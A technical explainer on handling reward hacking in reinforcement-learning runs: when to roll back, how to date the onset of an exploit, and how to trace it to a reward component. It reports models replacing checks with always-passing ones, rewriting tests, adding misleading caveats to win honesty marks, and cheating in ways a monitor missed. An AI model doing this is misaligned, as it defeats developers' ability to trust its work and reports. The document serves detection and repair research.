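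An incomplete fix to the reward can stop one cheat and leave the model using another. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model had to return both a solution and the code that checked it. The model could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed, deleting the rule that each number be used only once, or swapping in an easier puzzle. A monitor could recognize only the always-passing check. When the researchers penalized the attempts it flagged, that cheat disappeared, but the model deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts. A developer with only this monitor might have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

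Going back wouldn't have solved this. The model already cheated in 4.7% of attempts before RL began, and the incomplete penalty then pushed it towards the cheat that the monitor missed. Similarly, Wu and Tang's models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, so their runs never had a clean checkpoint. In such cases, the outcome depends almost entirely on fixing the reward properly.

In several long runs, Golechha and colleagues saw the reward collapse to nearly zero after the model had learned to cheat. With further training, the model learned to cheat again, more robustly than before. They have no explanation for this. During the collapse the model was presumably not scoring well by any method, so the pause in cheating was not evidence that it had returned to honest work.

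### Other repairs

Developers can combine either carrying on or going back with other methods, some of which work only if they are in place before the model learns the exploit.

| Repair | What it keeps | Main risk | Usable after the exploit is learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training on a repaired reward | all learning | leftover habits and related exploits | yes |
| Inoculation prompting | all learning, including the exploit | the exploit may appear without the prompt | doubtful |
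| Gradient routing | learning in the weights that remain | the monitor may miss too much | no, unless the run restarts |
| Averaging with an earlier checkpoint | part of the later learning | part of the exploit survives | yes, but untested |

Whether further training works depends on how well the new reward fixes the flaw. When Wu and Tang let Phi-4-mini rewrite the tests and took no countermeasure, it finished training with a hacking rate of 99.9% and solved only 1.2% of the test problems honestly. Their remedy reduces the reward more when the model's internal activity more strongly resembles its activity on text about taking shortcuts. The better version of this remedy lowered hacking to 24.9% and raised honest solutions to 12.0%. The model solved 15.2% when it was trained without permission to rewrite the tests, and it cheated in only 2.5% of attempts when later given that permission.

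So closing the flaw worked better than penalizing its use. The figures also show that a model may gain little honest skill during a heavily exploited run, which weakens the argument that carrying on preserves valuable learning. But they don't compare carrying on with going back, because every version started from the same model, which had not yet exploited the flaw.

Developers might also try to move a policy away from an exploit by raising the penalty for drifting from the reference policy, but this could backfire. Golechha and colleagues found that models trained with such a penalty still learned to cheat, but more often wrote reasoning that looked like an attempt to solve the real problem. The finding comes from a small number of runs that had the penalty from the start, and the researchers do not claim that it caused the misleading reasoning.

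**Inoculation prompting** means telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable. The idea is that a model with permission to cheat has less reason to learn that it is the kind of model that breaks rules. Developers remove the prompt before release. MacDiarmid and colleagues found this the most reliable of the remedies they tested against the spread of misalignment. In their replication, Jose and Stastny used a prompt saying that passing the tests was the only goal and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour. The models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to.

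Not every study has fully reproduced this result. Golechha and colleagues trained the smaller Olmo model with each of six prompts. Models trained with inoculation prompts showed the highest misalignment on two of the tests, and models told to cheat learned to do so soonest. With one run per prompt, these differences could be chance. Ward and colleagues found that inoculation reduced but didn't eliminate cheating after they removed the prompt.

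The timing of the prompt also matters, because it changes what the model learns from an exploit while it is learning the exploit. None of these groups tested whether adding the prompt afterwards undoes the damage. Jose and Stastny intervened earlier by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even under adversarial questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, higher than every run without the documents. Asking a model about its attitude to cheating is therefore evidently a poor way to predict how learning to cheat will affect it.

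Inoculation would be awkward in the invented run because the developers would have to tell the model that misleading caveats are acceptable in the reports it writes to earn an honesty reward. They could try this on a second attempt from step 550, but the model would add the caveats, and they would have to hope that it stopped once the prompt was removed.

**Gradient routing** is meant to confine the exploit to weights that developers can delete. At the start of this stage of training, Ward and colleagues add two small sets of neurons to the model, called the "forget" and "retain" adapters, and leave its original weights unchanged. Both adapters are active while the model attempts its tasks, and both learn from each attempt unless the monitor flags it, in which case only the forget adapter does. At the end, the researchers delete the forget adapter. They also train the retain adapter alone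 on separate tasks that offer no chance to cheat, so that it learns to work without the forget adapter.

The monitor decides which weights change but doesn't affect the reward for an attempt, so the model gains no extra reward by evading it. In the arithmetic puzzles, the model used the always-passing check in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were active. After Ward and colleagues deleted the forget adapter, all cheating fell almost to zero, including the kinds the monitor could not recognize. On a version of the puzzles with no way to cheat, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When both adapters learned from every attempt, deleting one left a hacking rate of about 22%, so much of the reduction came from the routing itself.

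This result is encouraging, though the largest model in the RL experiments had 8 billion parameters. Gradient routing also doesn't fix a run already in progress. At step 660 of the invented run, the habit of adding caveats is in the model's ordinary weights, so deleting an adapter added later wouldn't remove it. Developers who go back to step 550 could combine the two methods by adding the adapters there.

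**Averaging weights** with an earlier checkpoint is a compromise between the two starting points. For a chosen fraction *a*, each new weight is

new weight = (1 − *a*) × weight at step 550 + *a* × weight at step 660

None of the experiments above tested this against reward hacking, and a rough calculation suggests that it may help less than it appears to. Suppose the log-odds of a caveat change linearly as *a* goes from 0 to 1. An equal mixture would then produce caveats in about 1.7% of reports, the rate the run reached at about step 605. To lower the rate to 0.1%, the developers would have to set *a* to about 0.27. If coding skill grew steadily over the 110 steps and also changed linearly with *a*, they would keep 27% of the gain, the same as with a checkpoint from step 580.

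Real networks don't behave this linearly, so a mixture might keep more skill than this or work worse than either original. Averaging needs no training, so a team can try many values of *a* with little compute and measure coding skill and caveats for each. Averaging is most attractive when the checkpoint the team wants to return to no longer exists. The saved optimizer state wouldn't match the averaged weights, so training would have to resume with a fresh one.

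### When to carry on and when to go back

In the published experiments described here, no one fixed the reward after a model had learned an exploit and then compared continuing to train it with going back to an earlier checkpoint. The choice therefore rests on indirect evidence and the trade-offs in the particular run.

Carrying on makes most sense when the exploit is harmless, easy to recognize and limited to one habit. OpenAI's goblins are a good example, because a text search finds them and nobody has suggested that they lead to anything worse. The repaired reward should also be able to penalize the habit, and the policy should still produce enough honest attempts for comparison. The case for carrying on is stronger if the only clean checkpoint is very old or there isn't one, or if the exploit was present from the first step. Developers who carry on should keep testing for related exploits,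 including in agentic tasks and in situations where the model can see how it will be graded.

Going back is the better choice when a model has learned to deceive its graders, tamper with tests or get around restrictions, especially in several different ways. These cases most resemble the experiments in which misalignment spread, and the evidence that later training fully removes it is weak. If nearly every rollout uses the exploit, the repaired reward has few legitimate attempts to reinforce, and much of the recent training may have taught the model nothing useful. The decision is easier when there is a recent clean checkpoint. Anthropic lost only three days by rolling back Mythos Preview, and avoided a long argument over whether the model had truly recovered.

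When the choice is close, developers can save the exploiting policy and resume from both points with the same repaired reward. In the invented run, training for 40 steps from each point would take less compute than repeating the 110 steps between them. If the policy from step 660 still shows more caveats or related tricks than the restored one after those 40 steps, the developers can drop it and continue from the restored one.

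## How do you find when the exploitation began?

Developers who decide to roll back first need to find when the exploitation began. They can search the logs, which hold rollouts from every training step, or generate new rollouts from the saved checkpoints. Either way, they usually end up with a range of steps, because the answer depends on how they define the onset and because an exploitation rate of 0.1% is hard to tell from zero.

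### What counts as the beginning

*SimHack* defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. That suits its purpose, which is to predict, before a run starts, when hacking will take over. For choosing a rollback point it is far too late. In the invented run, the threshold has this effect:

| Threshold | Onset | Latest checkpoint before onset | Exploitation rate at that checkpoint |
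|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | step 580 | step 550 | about 0.003% |
| 1% | step 600 | step 550 | about 0.003% |
| 10% | step 621 | step 600 | 1% |
| 50% | step 640 | step 600 | 1% |

A team using the 50% threshold would treat step 600 as clean, although the exploit is already spreading by then. Thresholds of 0.1% and 1% both lead to the checkpoint at step 550, so a team doesn't have to choose between them.

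The date also depends on whether failed attempts count. Wu and Tang's models tried to rewrite the tests from the very start of training, but if only successes count, the onset is at about step 25. Counting attempts is safer for a rollback, because a policy that keeps trying needs only one success for the reward to reinforce the exploit.

The model's intent is a poor criterion for dating the start of exploitation. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on problems with exploitable tests and followed its answers to a sorting task. At step 20 the model sorted the list honestly. At step 40 it returned an object that compares equal to anything, which passed the tests, and its reasoning treated this as a valid solution. At step 80 it was unsure. At step 140 it wrote that the trick didn't solve the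 problem but would pass the tests. A developer who waited for the model to admit the trick would date the start of the exploitation about 100 steps late.

### The growth curve

An exploit on its way from rare to universal tends to follow an S-shaped curve. The reason is easiest to see in the odds, the ratio of exploiting to honest attempts. An update raises the log-probability of an output roughly in proportion to its advantage. If exploiting keeps the same advantage over honest work, each step therefore multiplies the odds by about the same factor, and the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) rise by a constant amount *k*:

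log-odds at step *t* = log-odds at step *s* + *k* × (*t* − *s*)

rate = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

While the exploit is rare, its rate is nearly equal to its odds and grows exponentially. As the rate approaches 100%, the odds can keep multiplying, but the rate can barely rise, so its curve flattens.

In the invented run, the odds grow tenfold every 20 steps, so *k* is ln(10) ÷ 20, or about 0.115 a step. At step 600, the rate is 1% and the log-odds are −4.60. At step 550, the log-odds would be −4.60 − 50 × 0.115 = −10.35, which is a rate of about 0.003%, or one rollout in 31,000. The table's figure for step 550 comes from this extrapolation. Nobody could have measured it from the logs, because the policy at that step would produce about one exploit every 120 batches.

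Extrapolation is least reliable at low rates, where developers most need it. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes small experiments in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden bonus for using a particular word, with a separate run for each word. The last column below shows the average rise in log-odds per step, calculated from the company's figures.

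| Word | Rate before training | Steps to reach 50% | Rise in log-odds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 47.7% at step 100 | 0.06 |

The slope is steady above 1% and drops by half or more below it. An update can reinforce only what occurs in its batch, and at a rate of 0.16%, about four in five batches of 128 contain no "Tuesday". Some of the difference may come from the words themselves, since "Tuesday" fits badly into a story about a forest.

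Extrapolating backwards from the steep part of a curve therefore underestimates the early rate. With a slope of 0.23, this method would put the starting rate of "Tuesday" at about one story in ten billion, but the actual rate was about one in 600. Similarly, a real policy with the same later curve as the invented run could have been exploiting at a rate above 0.003% at step 550.

A straight line also requires the exploit's advantage to stay steady, and several ordinary events can change it. Developers may edit the judge, add new tasks or reach a different part of the learning-rate schedule. Progress on the honest task can also change the advantage. In another set of runs, Prime Intellect kept the hidden bonus fixed and varied how it scored the visible task. The word took between 38 and 77 steps to reach half of the outputs, spreading fastest when the visible score was out of reach and slowest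 when the model could still improve it. If honest progress stalls halfway through a run, the exploit's curve can steepen even though the flaw hasn't changed. A single line can't fit the curves of Wu and Tang's models, which stopped cheating and then started again.

Some features also occur in honest work. If one honest report in 200 contains a caveat like the stock one, the measured rate will never fall below 0.5%, however far back the developers look. They have to either set the threshold above that rate or read the reports to separate true caveats from false ones.

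### How many rollouts it takes to see an exploit

If a policy exploits at rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent rollouts contain no exploit is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% shows that it takes about 3/*p* rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one exploit.

| Exploitation rate | Rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing one | Equivalent batches of 256 | Chance that 100 rollouts contain none |
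|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1.2 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 12 | 90% |
| 0.003% | 100,000 | 390 | 99.7% |

If 300 rollouts from a checkpoint contain no exploit, the exploit rate is probably below 1%, but it could easily be 0.1%. Finding none in a hundred rollouts is therefore weak evidence that a checkpoint is clean.

Pooling logs from neighbouring steps gives limited help. By step 580, the invented run would have produced only about two exploiting rollouts in total, and a team that read every log up to that point might find both or neither.

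Rollouts of the same problem aren't independent. Suppose an exploit works on one problem in 50. A batch of 32 problems then has a 52% chance of containing no vulnerable problems, and raising the number of attempts per problem from eight to eighty doesn't change that. Someone testing a checkpoint with a limited number of rollouts should add more problems before adding more attempts per problem.

The opposite error is mistaking harmless rollouts for exploits. *Investigating reward hacking* describes early experiments in which EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, scored code with an exploitable checker and a secure one, and used the difference between the two rewards to measure hacking. In one RL run the measure rose slowly, but much of it came from honest solutions with bugs that the exploitable checker missed. When exploitation is rare, false positives can outnumber real exploits.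 If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of honest rollouts and the true exploitation rate is 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 will contain about 15 false positives and three real exploits, and someone has to read all 18 to tell them apart.

### Onset in runs with a planted flaw

It is hard to judge a dating method on an ordinary run, because nobody knows the right answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* addresses this with CHERRL, a testbed in which the researchers plant the flaw themselves. The reward in the main experiments is

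reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

One language-model judge grades the answer against the task's criteria and gives the clean score. A second judge gives a bonus of 1 if the answer has a planted feature and 0 if it doesn't. The features are particular words, a blessing or reassuring tone, a fixed format, and praise of the answer. The researchers record the two scores separately, so they can see exactly how much reward the flaw contributes.

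They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of tasks: VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench, which contains medical questions. The model learned to exploit the flaw in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, perhaps because those features were too rare there.

The researchers date the onset of exploitation with two measures. The reward gap is the average difference between the full reward and the clean score. Shortcut prevalence is the share of top-scoring answers (0.99 or more) that match a text pattern for the planted feature. They smooth both measures over five steps, then find the first step at which both pass their thresholds. They repeat this for every combination of three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four prevalence thresholds (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), which gives twelve candidate dates.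 The most common date becomes the reference onset, or the earlier one if there is a tie. The earliest and latest dates form an interval around it.

| Run | Reference onset | Interval | Detection agent's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
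| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |

The same procedure dates the start of exploitation to within five steps in one run but leaves a range of 142 steps in another, largely because prevalence grew at different speeds. In the HealthBench run with planted words, prevalence passed 20%, 40% and 60% at steps 93, 103 and 111. The log-odds rose by about 0.10 a step in both halves of this period, close to the straight line the simple model predicts. In the VerInstruct format run, prevalence rose from 20% at step 171 to 30% at step 311, so the log-odds rose by less than 0.01 a step. The format was hard for such a small model, which produced it only 66% of the time when told to, compared with 95% or more for the other features.

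When an exploit appeared depended partly on how common it was in good answers compared with bad ones. In the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were only about half as high in good answers as in bad ones, and self-praise took more than 450 steps to catch on. A reassuring tone was about equally common in both, and it caught on by step 68. Exploits also appeared earlier when the bonus was larger. In the HealthBench run with planted words, onset came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0. Six runs are limited evidence for a general rule, but they give developers some reason to start looking early in the logs when an exploit often accompanies good work.

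These reference onsets are still late for a rollback. A gap of 0.08 means 16% of answers are earning the bonus of 0.5. The invented run reaches 16% at about step 626, so its checkpoint at step 600 would count as clean by this standard. The researchers chose thresholds at which the shortcut is clearly visible, and they describe the onsets as working references for testing detectors, not as absolute truth. To check that the shortcut was visible, five of them graded 120 answers without knowing which training step each came from. At least three of the five agreed on every answer, which supports the labels but not any particular onset.

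### A detection agent that reads the logs

In a real run, developers have no clean score to subtract. The CHERRL paper tests whether a language-model agent can find when the exploitation began without one. The agent receives only the step number, prompt, answer, total score and grading criteria, and has tools for sampling rollouts, counting features and running its own Python code.

The agent first compares early and late answers to guess what the shortcut might be. It then measures how common that feature is at several steps across the run, and samples densely where the feature starts to become more common. In one HealthBench trial, it noticed that late answers kept ending with an invitation to "feel free" to ask more. It counted the phrase at steps across the run, narrowed its search to where the count began to rise, and reported step 91, which was exactly the reference onset. A person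 with access to the logs could follow the same procedure.

An exploratory version with a different language model compared only the first and last steps of the VerInstruct run with planted words. It correctly saw that the last step was full of hacking, but it gave step 631 as the onset, when the reference was step 116. Limiting the number of tool calls also pushed the estimates towards the end of training in several runs.

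The better of the two main versions, whose dates are in the table above, was off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where its date was 82 steps after the reference but still inside the interval. Across all six runs, two of its dates fell outside the intervals, both early, by a total of 11 steps. The 82-step error matters more for a rollback, because a late date can lead the team to a checkpoint that already exploits, while a slightly early one discards some good training.

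Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, found hacking in all six runs but was less accurate than the specialized agent about when it began. When both used the same language model, Claude Code's errors totaled 198 steps and the specialized agent's totaled 120. With Claude Haiku, Claude Code placed one HealthBench onset 302 steps too early because it mistook longer answers for the exploit. A much simpler monitor, which read three examples at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and showing it the scores didn't help. The specialized agent cost only about five cents a run, so there is little money to save by using the monitor instead.

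The agent can date an exploit correctly but misidentify it. Its other version dated the self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but labelled it a formatting template. All six test runs contained hacking, so the test couldn't measure the false-alarm rate on honest runs. Each run had a single planted flaw and used the same small policy. The reference start dates mark the point where at least 15% of top answers use the shortcut, so the test provides little evidence of how well an agent could date a rate of 0.1%.

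### Searching the saved checkpoints by halving

When the logs are incomplete or the exploit is hard to spot in them, a team can test the checkpoints directly. The standard way to reduce the number of tests is binary search. The team starts with one checkpoint known to be clean and a later one known to exploit, tests the one midway between them, and repeats the process on the half that must contain the onset.

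The invented run has 13 checkpoints between steps 50 and 650, assuming the team kept them all. Searching between the untrained policy and step 650, the team would test steps 300, 450, 550 and 600. With 300 new rollouts at each, it would probably find exploits only at step 600 and conclude that the exploitation began between steps 550 and 600. It actually began at step 580. Every test should use the same problems, as Beigi and colleagues do when they track a model across training, so that a change in the tasks isn't mistaken for a change in the policy.

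Binary search works reliably only if the cheating rate never falls. In Wu and Tang's runs, a test at step 17, during the lull in cheating, would have sent the search to later steps. It might have settled on a rollback point near step 20, even though those runs had no clean checkpoint.

Chance can also send the search the wrong way. A test of 300 rollouts at step 600 has a 5% chance of showing no exploit, and a test of 100 has a 37% chance. If that happens, the search would return step 600 as the latest clean checkpoint. False hits can instead make the exploitation seem to start too early. If the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of honest rollouts, a test of 300 has a 78% chance of at least one false hit. The first test, at step 300, would then probably send the search into the wrong half of the run, and plain halving never returns to a half it has discarded.

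The team can reduce both risks by reading every flagged rollout and retesting the chosen checkpoint with a larger sample. With only a few checkpoints, however, testing them all is simpler than halving. Testing all 13 takes 3,900 rollouts, about as many as 15 training steps, and would show whether the rate falls and rises again. Halving becomes worthwhile with hundreds of checkpoints, and even then a coarse sweep should come first.

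### Finding the change in logged rates

Checkpoints can only narrow the onset to the gap between two saves. The logs can narrow it further if there is something in them to count. A change-point test looks for the step at which a series of counts begins to run above its usual level. One common version, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), keeps a running total:

S(*t*) = the larger of 0 and S(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *r*

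The test keeps a running total, adding *x*(*t*) − *r* at each step and resetting to zero whenever the total would go negative. *x*(*t*) is the number of flagged rollouts at step *t*, and *r* is an allowance set between the usual count and the smallest increase worth catching. In ordinary steps the count is mostly below the allowance, so the total stays near zero. A lasting increase in the count makes the total climb, and the test raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The estimated start of the change is the last step before the alarm at which the total was zero.

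Suppose a text search flags 0.5% of honest reports in the invented run, or 1.3 per batch, and the team wants to detect a tripling to 3.8. The usual allowance for counts is the difference between the two levels divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio, or about 2.3 here. With a limit of 8, false alarms would be at least 6,500 steps apart on average if the flags are independent. If every batch had exactly the expected number of exploits, the total would start rising from zero after step 592 and pass 8 at step 602. Real counts vary, which would shift both points by a few steps.

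An alarm at step 602 comes 58 steps before the stop in the example. But the team gets that alarm only if it has counted that caveat from the start, and teams seldom know in advance what to count. They can instead run the test on general features, such as report length, the average honesty mark or the share of outputs with the same last sentence, though this produces more alarms with innocent causes.

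The estimated date is 12 steps after the true onset at the 0.1% threshold, because the first exploits are hard to distinguish from the background. CUSUM is also designed to detect a jump from one level to another, whereas an exploit grows gradually. Once the run has stopped, the team can get a better estimate by fitting an S-curve plus a constant background to all the counts. The hundreds of exploits in the later steps determine the slope fairly well, and the fitted curve gives a date for any threshold. Below about 1%, that date is an extrapolation and has the weaknesses described earlier.

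The spread of rewards within a group of attempts can help confirm when about half of the attempts exploit, but exploitation begins well before that. Prime Intellect found that the spread of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the point where the planted word appeared in half of the outputs. This makes sense because a group is most divided when half of its attempts exploit. In the invented run, the honesty marks would be most divided near step 640.

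### Estimating rates too low to sample

EleutherAI later tried to measure exploits before they were common enough to see. Its method, importance sampling, makes a rare event happen more often and then corrects for the interference. The researchers started the model's reasoning with a few words that tend to lead to an exploit, let the model finish, and checked the result. They multiplied each success by a weight:

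weight = probability that the model would write those opening words ÷ probability that their source would write them

The average over all trials, with failures counted as zero, estimates how often the model would exploit unprompted. The researchers took the openings from a copy of the model that they had trained on exploits without reasoning. When allowed to reason, this copy produced openings that were fairly natural for the original model.

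EleutherAI tested the method on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers trained it on exploits with supervised fine-tuning instead of RL, which gave a smoother learning curve and let them run many more experiments. They also sampled the model directly to compare the estimates with measured rates.

| Checkpoint | Measured exploitation rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
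| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.031% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 44% | 110% |

The first estimate of the exploit rate was about 100,000 times too low. The measured rate at that checkpoint is rough because it rests on two exploits in some 10,000 attempts, but that imprecision is far too small to explain the gap. A developer who relied on the method to certify an early checkpoint as clean would have been badly misled. By the time the estimates became usable, ordinary sampling worked just as well.

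The method failed because it searched for deliberate cheating. All the openings steered the model towards exploits from the start, but the reasoning before most early exploits never mentioned one. At checkpoint 15, 35 of the 56 exploits had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning, compared with only 32 of 192 at checkpoint 44. The model in Beigi and colleagues' run likewise believed in its sorting trick at first and later admitted that it was false. Searching old reasoning for signs of intent will therefore tend to date an exploit too late.

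The trend in the estimates was more informative than their size. From the first few checkpoints, the trend perfectly separated the exploit types that later passed a rate of 10% from those that didn't. This was an easy test, though, because eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits. EleutherAI calls the result promising but inconclusive.

Another approach is to question the model directly. Beigi and colleagues showed every checkpoint the same solutions and asked whether each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it and what loophole might explain that. Two other language models scored the replies. The scores for judging correctness rose first, then those for predicting the tests, then those for describing exploits, all before hacking became frequent. Some checkpoints with little visible hacking already had high scores, and these later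 hacked heavily. When the researchers switched to a sound reward, the hacking subsided but the scores stayed high, and hacking returned quickly once they restored the flawed reward.

Two checkpoints can both show no exploits in 3,000 rollouts and still differ in how readily they would start exploiting with further training. The experiments used coding tasks with three planted loopholes and don't establish a score below which another model would be safe. A team could still ask its own checkpoints the same questions and compare the answers with the pre-RL policy's. If the scores were already rising at step 550 of the invented run, that would be a reason to check step 500 too, even though the measured onset is step 580.

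## How do you find which part of the reward was exploited?

Once the team knows when the hacking began, it can compare rollouts from before and after that step to find which part of the reward the exploit increased. If the logs record each component's score separately, the team can usually identify a likely component by calculating how much each score changed. Confirming that it was exploited takes longer, because real improvement also raises scores.

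### What to log for each rollout

In the invented run, the average reward rose from 0.70 at step 550 to 1.12 at step 660. The total alone doesn't show whether the rise came from better code, more honest reports or a gamed judge. A rising total can also hide a component that is getting worse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a small run in which the rewards for good working habits kept climbing while the model's answers became less accurate. At step 1,302 the total was still rising, and only a test on held-out problems revealed the decline.

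To take the total apart later, the training software has to store these items with every rollout:

- the raw score from each component, before weighting or normalizing
- the weight of each component
- the environment and its version
- the version of each grader, including its instructions

The weights matter because developers sometimes change them during a run. If someone had doubled the weight of the honesty mark at step 550, the average reward would have risen by 0.30 with no change in the model.

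Each rollout also needs an identifier. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft training framework that uses one identifier to link a rollout's model requests, rewards and execution logs. The software can split a rollout into several training samples, for example when the agent summarizes its earlier work. In the paper's coding runs, each rollout became 2.4 samples on average. If one rollout earns a reward of 1 and becomes three samples, while another earns 0 and stays whole, the average reward is 0.75 over samples but 0.50 over rollouts. Without identifiers, a team could mistake a change in how rollouts split for a change in reward.

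Developers should log scores before any correction. In *MiMo-V2.6*, the grader sets the reward of a confirmed hack to zero. A log of only the corrected rewards would not show which component the hack exploited.

### Splitting the rise by component and environment

When the reward is a weighted sum with fixed weights, each component's contribution to the change in average reward is its weight times the change in its average score. Both weights are 1 in the invented run.

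| | Step 550 | Step 660 | Change | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 0.40 | 0.42 | +0.02 | 5% |
| Honesty mark | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.40 | 95% |
| Total reward | 0.70 | 1.12 | +0.42 | 100% |
| Independently judged honesty (not rewarded) | 0.45 | 0.38 | −0.07 | |

The honesty mark seems the most likely to have been exploited, but a rise in one component doesn't prove exploitation. If independently judged honesty had risen from 0.45 to 0.80, the same 95% would reflect real improvement. A small rise in the test score doesn't rule out an exploit there either, because the exploit could be offsetting a decline in coding skill.

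Some rewards are products rather than sums. For one group of coding tasks, *MiMo-V2.6* multiplies the test result by a score for the solution and a score for how the agent worked. The team can split the change in the logarithm of this reward into a part from each score. If the solution score for passing attempts rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the score for how the agent worked rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the latter accounts for 72% of the rise in the logarithm. Failed attempts have a reward of zero, which has no logarithm, so the team has to track the pass rate separately.

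The next step is to split the scores by environment and compare each environment with its own earlier scores. Otherwise, a change in the mix of tasks can look like a change in the model. If honesty marks average 0.20 in one environment and 0.60 in another, increasing the second environment's share of rollouts from a quarter to three quarters raises the overall average from 0.30 to 0.50.

If the honesty mark in the invented run rose by about 0.40 in every environment, that would suggest a fault in the judge they share. A rise in only one environment would suggest a fault in its tasks or prompts. Small environments need their own reward curves because an exploit in one of them barely changes the overall average. Cybersecurity supplied 4% of the RL tasks in *MiMo-V2.6*, so an exploit that added 0.5 to every reward there would raise the overall average by only 0.02.

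### How normalizing changes a component's influence

Averages show where the reward came from, but GRPO learns from differences between attempts at the same problem. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out what this means for a reward with several components. When the algorithm divides by the spread (standard deviation) of the total reward, each component's correlation with the advantage is

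correlation = (component's variance + its covariances with the others) ÷ (component's spread × total's spread)

The component's average doesn't appear in this formula. If the components vary independently, its influence is simply its own spread divided by the total's.

Suppose the test scores in the invented run have a spread of 0.10 within each group, a caveat adds 0.40 to the honesty mark, and nothing else affects that mark. For large groups, the correlations are:

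| Step | Exploitation rate | Spread of honesty marks | Honesty's correlation with the advantage | Tests' correlation with the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 640 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 660 | 91% | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The honesty mark has the most influence at step 640 and less at step 660, even though its average is higher by then. So the team should measure influence while the exploit is spreading as well as at the end of the run.

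Normalizing also discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two attempts and two pass-or-fail rewards. Totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, namely −0.71 and +0.71. A team that stored only the advantages couldn't recover the component rewards from them.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that reward components that pull in opposite directions can shrink the total's spread towards zero, so that normalizing amplifies noise. If one attempt scores 0.60 for tests and 0.40 for honesty, and another scores 0.40 and 0.61, the totals differ by only 0.01. After normalizing, that difference produces a full-sized update in favour of the attempt with the worse code.

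Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect of unequal influence when they trained models to translate English into readable Japanese. With ordinary GRPO, a small Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model eventually stopped using Japanese characters, and the readability formula gave one English output 0.99. When the researchers normalized the two scores separately, readability reached 0.69 and accuracy 0.66. The way the algorithm combined the scores did much to determine whether the model exploited the formula's flaw.

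### Rescoring stored rollouts

The team can test its suspicion on stored rollouts without further training. The test that needs the least compute is to drop one reward component and recalculate the advantages from the logged scores. In the first section's group of eight attempts, dropping the honesty mark leaves all eight tied and produces no update. The preference for the caveat therefore came entirely from that mark.

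The team should then have the judge from step 660 mark the reports from step 550 again. If they still average about 0.30, the judge hasn't changed, but the model's reports have. If they now average 0.70, someone has changed the judge or its instructions, and the higher marks aren't evidence of exploitation.

Giving a stronger model the same grading instructions can help show whether the problem is a weak judge or bad instructions. If the stronger model also rewards the caveats, the instructions are probably at fault. If it doesn't, the original judge is probably misapplying them.

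*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on medical and science questions. During training, a language model checked each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three models from different companies later checked the same answers against the same list, so any disagreement came from the grader. On the medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that a weak training grader marked as newly satisfied early in training, and 65% by the end. With a strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

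The stronger grader didn't correct the list of criteria. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model, but judges without them preferred the pre-RL model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. A team that only rescored the answers with a better grader would have missed these declines.

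### Comparing with an independent measure

The last row of the first table is therefore essential. At step 550, the honesty mark was 0.15 below the independent measure, and by step 660 it was 0.32 above it. The useful figure is the change of 0.47. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which grades responses with both the training judge and a stronger one every 20 steps, also looks for a growing gap, because a fixed bias in either judge only shifts that judge's curve by a constant.

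If the independent figures come from 200 reports at each step, each judged honest or dishonest, the fall from 0.45 to 0.38 could be due to chance. But a real improvement of 0.40 would almost certainly have shown up in a sample of that size.

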